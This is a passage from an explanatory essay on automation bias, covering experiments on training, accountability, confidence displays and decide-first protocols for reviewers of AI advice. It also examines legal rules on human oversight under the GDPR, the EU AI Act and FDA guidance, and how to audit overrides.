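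| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The "Verify" prompt made no difference, and Skitka concludes that the order to check didn't either. The students who heard about the errors followed a third fewer wrong instructions than those with the usual training. That difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

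It is less certain that the explanation worked better than the plain order. Skitka reports a real difference, but judging by the spread of scores within each group, it is only about one and a half times its standard error. The order may have helped a little and the explanation a little more, or the explanation alone may have helped.

None of the training reduced omission errors, although the third group had learned to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. Students can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but to catch an event that the aid fails to announce, they have to keep looking constantly.

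Skitka counted only the two kinds of error, so we don't know whether the warned students also became slower to follow correct instructions. The training prevented 1.25 errors, and the aid gave 88 correct instructions in her first experiment, so hesitation could easily cancel the gain by making students miss one or two of them.

The pilots in the parallel study got no measurable benefit from the training. They may already have known what it taught, or a short talk may not change habits built up over years of flying.

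### Twenty hours of AI training

Longer courses don't remove the problem either. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses and other medical sources. For half of the 44 doctors, the experimenters deliberately put errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases.

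In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

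The gap is an average over all six cases. If the three flawed cases account for all of it, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores fell by roughly 40 points per flawed case.

The trial is good evidence that trained doctors still follow wrong advice. It doesn't show that the training failed, because every doctor had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done on their own.

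Training in the task itself may protect people from automation bias better than training in AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with a computer's advice. Those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with the computer when it was wrong. In another study, giving non-experts some knowledge of the subject made them rely less on incorrect predictions. Romeo and Conti also cite research in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than people who knew very little or a great deal.

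The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. In one experiment in the review, users who saw the system do well first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Showing trainees some failures early would therefore probably make them check more, as Manzey and colleagues' results with the space-capsule simulator also suggest, but it could make them dismiss good advice.

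### Answering for the result

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in 2000 with 181 people in the flight simulator. Participants made fewer errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, but accountability for other parts of the task did not help. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring software, cites the reduction in errors and suggests accountability as a possible remedy.

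Having to answer to somebody is therefore not enough by itself. One explanation is that people who expect to justify their decisions examine the evidence more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the instruction gave them accuracy as a goal, and they may work harder at it whether or not anyone questions them afterwards. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a group with the same goal and nobody to answer to.

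Later experiments don't much support either explanation. In *Check the box!*, Romeo and Conti report that stressing people's responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked the software's recommendations, but telling them that the AI could make mistakes did. People who checked more thoroughly also made more accurate decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) offered some of their 2,784 participants a bonus for good performance and found no consistent effect, which suggests that giving people a clear goal is not enough.

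Unlike participants in a simulator, people at work are also rarely held equally accountable for all errors. A doctor who overrides a warning and loses the patient will have to explain the decision, but one who follows a needless warning probably won't. Doctors therefore have a reason to follow alerts they believe are wrong. Similarly, Albright's study of bail suggests that judges may have felt safer being lenient when they could point to a recommendation.

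### Showing how sure the machine is

People who are told only that an aid is "usually right" don't know when to doubt it. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots in an icing simulation a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its advice. These pilots stalled less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

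Sarter's earlier icing experiment shows why this could help. Advice that was right 70% of the time raised stalls from 30% of approaches without the aid to an estimated 39% with it. Suppose a display could divide that advice into two halves, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. At the stall rates in that experiment, pilots who used the first half would stall on about 25% of those approaches. If they could ignore the second half completely, they would stall on 30% of the rest. The average would be about 28%, slightly better than flying without the aid, even though the advice would still be right 70% of the time overall.

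Showing confidence values helps only if they separate good advice from bad. High values on wrong advice would make reviewers less accurate, and low values can mislead them too. The Nottingham mammogram readers may have taken a low AI score as a sign that an area was safe.

*Graded alarms* convey the same kind of information in a few steps, such as amber and red. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a middle level in their traffic display. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, reported a better result, but for diagnostic advice rather than alarms. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six written cases, with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT available for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and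 a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14 points lost to wrong advice in the earlier trial, although the doctors and the chatbot were different. It is not clear which part of the display helped. The ratings came from three other language models, so they gave the doctors a second opinion on each recommendation as well as a reminder to be careful.

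It is unclear what the doctors added. If the other models could detect that a recommendation was wrong, the system could have withheld it, but the trial had no group that tested this. Deliberate errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. Language models often share weaknesses, so a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own might get a green light from all three.

### Explanations

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with a total of 19,774 participants and found that a system's explanations often failed to help people catch more errors, although developers often hope they will. Explanations could also make people more willing to accept the system.

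In one of these studies, radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the others. Other studies found that explanations increased unwarranted trust in the system, or that complicated explanations overloaded people. Very simple explanations were the most harmful in another experiment, and offering several formats did not help people detect wrong recommendations.

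An explanation can be persuasive without making the answer any easier to check. If the system has mistaken a fold of tissue for a tumour, a heatmap will highlight the fold but won't give the reviewer a quick way to check whether it is a tumour. A sepsis alert that lists a pulse of 130 and a low blood pressure is more useful, because a nurse can take both readings again in a minute or so.

The most common measure of automation bias in the review's studies was how often people agreed with wrong advice. By that measure, a remedy that made people reject all advice would look like a complete success. A fair test also has to count how often people reject correct advice.

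### Deciding before seeing the advice

One experiment in the review supports remedies that force people to think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with three such remedies, known as *cognitive forcing*. Participants had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. Taken together, the three remedies reduced agreement with wrong advice more than explanations did, and participants did about equally well with either approach when the advice was right. But participants found cognitive forcing more demanding, and they put more trust in the less helpful systems and preferred them.

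Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer has the clearest rationale. People who already have an answer will notice when the machine's is different, while people who see the machine's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that participants were more likely to accept a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own. Cabitza and colleagues (2023), studying medical diagnosis, found that deciding first also had drawbacks. Diagnoses were more accurate overall when doctors saw the AI's answer first, although wrong answers then had more influence. When doctors decided first, some stuck to their own judgement, and others became too trusting of the AI after its answer matched theirs.

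Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in a US trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, the model behind an earlier ChatGPT (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026).

| Who diagnosed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary medical sources | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
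| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better. The AI's answers contained no planted errors, and it scored higher on average than any group of doctors, so moving closer to its answers was likely to raise the doctors' scores. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether deciding first protects people from bad advice.

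Among the doctors who decided first, the AI's answer improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. Most of the declines were one point on a four-point scale, while 29 of the improvements were two points or more.

The AI could be influenced too. The doctors who decided first had pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though it had been told to disregard what the doctor had written. A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem, because it counted antibiotic orders and so could repeat a doctor's suspicion. A simple remedy is to have the AI produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

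Forming an opinion before seeing an alert is usually impractical. A radiologist can do it because they read every mammogram anyway, but a nurse can't assess every patient continuously, and a pilot has about 5 seconds to begin responding to a collision-avoidance order. In the example with 10,000 cases, the reviewer would have to judge all 10,000 instead of the 590 with alerts.

### The cost of disagreeing

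People are less likely to correct a machine when correcting it takes extra work. Beck and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to each check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

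In prescribing, the effort involved can instead favor overriding the alert, which may take one click and a reason from a list, while accepting it means finding another drug. Making doctors write a full justification for every override would probably reduce overrides, but it would discourage those that correct a wrong alert as well as those that cause harm. Extra work is useful only if it falls mostly on the choice that is more often wrong, and a designer can know which choice that is only by counting both kinds of override.

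Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic facts did. Sceptics noticed more of the errors and were more accurate. How much an employer would gain by choosing sceptical reviewers depends on how many of the suggestions are wrong, as the army cadets' advantage did.

### Better checking or fewer alerts

Suppose the imaginary reviewer who accepts half the alerts unread takes a course that cuts that share by a third, roughly the improvement from Skitka's best training. Or suppose the reviewer doesn't change, but a higher alert threshold halves the number of false alarms, with the same bell curves as before.

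| Change | Missed dangers | False alarms acted on | Alerts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 272 | 295 |
| Reviewer accepts only a third unread | 18 | 198 | 393 |
| Higher threshold, same reviewer | 18 | 136 | 169 |

Either change leads to about three more missed dangers, but the higher threshold prevents almost twice as many needless actions as the course and leaves the reviewer less than half as much to read. The course stops being worthwhile if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, while for the higher threshold the limit is about 36 times. The extra misses after the course happen because the reviewer reads more true alerts and wrongly dismisses some of them, whereas the higher threshold leaves about four more dangers without an alert.

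Better data can remove false alarms without that loss. At the West African control centre, 229 of the 313 false alerts, nearly three-quarters, occurred because software treated one aircraft as two. Correcting that fault would have eliminated those alerts, which training controllers could not have done.

Neither changing the alerts nor changing the reviewer has strong evidence from real workplaces. Hospital staff who cut ward alarms by more than 70% did not answer the remaining ones any faster, and studies of ranking drug alerts have mostly counted alerts rather than harm to patients. Most of the evidence for changing the reviewer comes from single sessions with students, online workers or doctors reading written cases. Errors were far more common in those sessions than they would be in a system people use every day.

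Some warnings, such as an engine-fire message, are already so rare that there may be few false alarms left to remove. People may also have forgotten training from years earlier by the time such a warning appears. Putting the evidence next to the warning, as on a printed heart trace, would at least make checking quick.

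## Laws that reserve the final decision for a person

Some laws require a person's involvement in a decision whether or not it makes the decision more accurate. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

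### Scores that decide in practice

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

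In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for France's data-protection authority, Barot (2024) writes that the Court found bank employees' involvement not meaningful because they never contested the score. The Court's reasoning doesn't support this reading, because it depends on how much the score influenced the outcome, not on what the employees did.

A score's influence on decisions is a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose a score is right 90% of the time, and a clerk reverses one in five of its recommendations at random. The score then has less influence, but only 74% of the decisions are right. A lender that almost always followed an excellent score would fall under the ban, while one that often overrode it for no good reason might not.

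The ruling may also matter outside banking. DataGuidance reports that Hamburg's data-protection authority thinks the same reasoning could cover other computer suggestions that play a significant role in a decision. Britain has replaced Article 22 with a rule that treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. Clicking "accept" without reading would presumably not count as meaningful involvement.

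The European Commission has proposed moving away from the EU's general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. But a draft compromise among member states' governments in the Council appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

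Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since Skitka's warnings about the typical errors helped students only partly and did not measurably help pilots. Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people worked independently and each was as careful as the reviewer in the first section, who accepts 10% of false alarms and 80% of true alerts, both would accept 1% of false matches and 64% of true ones. The rule therefore protects people from wrong matches but leaves more true ones unconfirmed.

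These figures depend on the two people working separately. The flight crews in Skitka's experiment did not, and their second members did not reduce errors. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. If lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, national or EU law can waive it in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone's detention.

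None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in listed fields, which include biometrics, employment and education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* puts the earlier general date at 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, which EY says include medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

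### American rules on clinical software

In the United States, letting a health professional check software's recommendations can help exempt the software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA (2026), the drug and device regulator, explains the four conditions for exemption in non-binding guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, must work with medical information, and must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

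Software that reads mammograms or heart traces fails the condition on images and signals, so it remains regulated. A drug-interaction checker might meet all four conditions. But users who can check the software's advice don't always do so, as Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment with students showed.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Lawyers differ on how it treats automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure as factors in deciding whether software merely supports a professional. The law firm AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about automation bias, especially under time pressure, and still regulates software for urgent decisions.

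Both accounts could be right if the FDA dropped these factors from one condition and kept them under another. Urgency still matters in the January guidance. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it will if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It has also become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate.

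### Accuracy, accountability, dignity and appeal

A law may reserve a decision for a person to make it more accurate, to make someone responsible for it, to respect the dignity of the person affected, or to provide a way to appeal. Evidence that reviewers make more errors than the alerts alone counts directly against only the first reason.

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects Article 22 with dignity because the article protects people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". Someone might reasonably accept a few more errors to have another person hear their case. Counting errors cannot show that this preference is wrong, but the preference does little to justify a review in which the person approves everything unread.

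An appeal can also improve accuracy, because people are most likely to appeal when they have reason to think the decision was wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. If half of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others appeal, the reviewer sees about 73 cases instead of 1,000, and reverses 20 wrong refusals and about 5 right ones. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would reverse 40 wrong refusals but also 95 right ones.

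| Cases reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| Appeals only | 20 | 5 | 35 |

Reviewing every case doubles the number of errors, while reviewing only the appeals reduces it by almost a third. Applicants who appeal may also provide new information, such as proof that a debt on their record belongs to someone else. But nobody appeals when they are given a loan they should have been refused, and people who don't know why they were refused may not realise they have grounds to appeal. Appeals also can't protect airline passengers when a pilot has five seconds to respond to a collision warning.

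### Should human oversight be proven first?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement not only fails but also makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. He therefore proposes that agencies show that human oversight works before they use a system that depends on it. Walter (2023) similarly proposed that the draft AI Act call for human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

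Oversight can worsen the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Barot describes a 2019 experiment by Green and colleagues in which participants estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with the help of an algorithm's score. The participants did worse than the algorithm alone and could not judge how well they or the algorithm had done. They were also biased against certain defendants, which amplified the algorithm's bias.

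But people can be good overseers, as the clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alert and the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County showed. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency with results like these could present them as evidence.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a reviewer who is less accurate on average may still prevent rare disasters. If one decision in 1,000 contains a gross error that does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one, a reviewer who catches 80% of gross errors prevents as much harm per 1,000 decisions as 400 ordinary errors would cause. The reviewer could therefore add hundreds of ordinary errors over those decisions and still reduce total harm.

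Whether reviewers catch gross errors depends on the information they can see. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw only the facts the model used, while the Allegheny workers could see records missing from the model's data. A simple automatic check for missing data might also have caught that fault, with less work.

Another argument for these laws is that someone must be responsible for the result, but that person doesn't have to be the reviewer. The official who bought the system can be responsible instead, and usually had more time to think. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer who takes the blame for a machine they could hardly control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

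### Twelve mistaken assumptions

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about oversight and gives an example of how each can fail. It is a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
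| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker failed to detect heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence judgement | Radiologists did worse when an AI's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a score for reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Outside advisers could not change the algorithm behind Britain's 2020 exam grades |
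| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override flight-control software |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Overworked Polish job advisers got outputs that were hard to assess |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressants |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time to challenge IBM's cancer-treatment advice |
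| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a domestic-violence score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver watched television |
| Reviewers' intentions suit the task | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

The examples show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often. Some also fit poorly. TechDispatch attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance on automation, although it describes pilots who distrusted the software and couldn't overcome it. (It also cites the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues under other researchers' names.)

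TechDispatch lists four necessary conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, the relevant information, the power to override and suitable intentions. These conditions are not sufficient. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues probably met all four, yet most did worse than the algorithm.

### Measuring overrides

TechDispatch defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions, so an inspector can't establish that oversight is meaningful just by confirming that a reviewer exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and a training certificate, but not that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

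A regulator could instead require organisations to count corrective and harmful overrides. Suppose doctors at a hospital override 1,600 alerts in a year, and auditors examine a random 200 of them. They judge 180 corrective and 20 harmful, a ratio of 9 to 1. Because this is a sample, the true ratio probably lies between about 6 to 1 and 16 to 1. At 9 to 1, the overrides do more good than harm unless a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

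The auditors would need to agree on their criteria in advance, to avoid the kind of disagreement researchers have had over drug-alert overrides. They should also examine some of the alerts that doctors accepted. A doctor who accepts every alert makes no harmful overrides, so a regulator that looked only at overrides would miss the wrong alerts this doctor followed.

An organisation can insert test cases with known answers when real outcomes are hard to observe. A screening centre could mix old mammograms into the day's work and withdraw them before anyone contacted a patient. With 100 wrong flags, it could estimate how often radiologists reject them, to within about 10 percentage points. It would need roughly another 100 correct flags to measure how often they wrongly reject correct ones. Airlines would have to run these tests in simulators, because they should not send false fire warnings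 to crews in flight.

Test cases can change the behaviour they measure. If 10 of 10,000 alerts a year are wrong, adding 100 wrong ones makes wrong alerts about eleven times as common. Reviewers may then check more carefully than usual, so the results could overstate how well they normally catch errors. That might be a reason to make test cases permanent, because people who have seen a system fail are more likely to check it.

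Evaluations should also compare the measured rates with those of the alert system alone at its best setting, so that they don't credit reviewers with improvements that a higher threshold would achieve.

Reviewers' time and authority are easier to inspect. TechDispatch reports that some Polish managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and that content moderators often have only seconds to judge a post. A regulator could ask for staff instructions and targets, and compare the number of alerts with the hours available. At five minutes each, the 590 alerts in the first section's example would take about 49 hours to check. If the employer has set aside 20 hours, more than half the alerts will go unchecked, however well trained the reviewers are.
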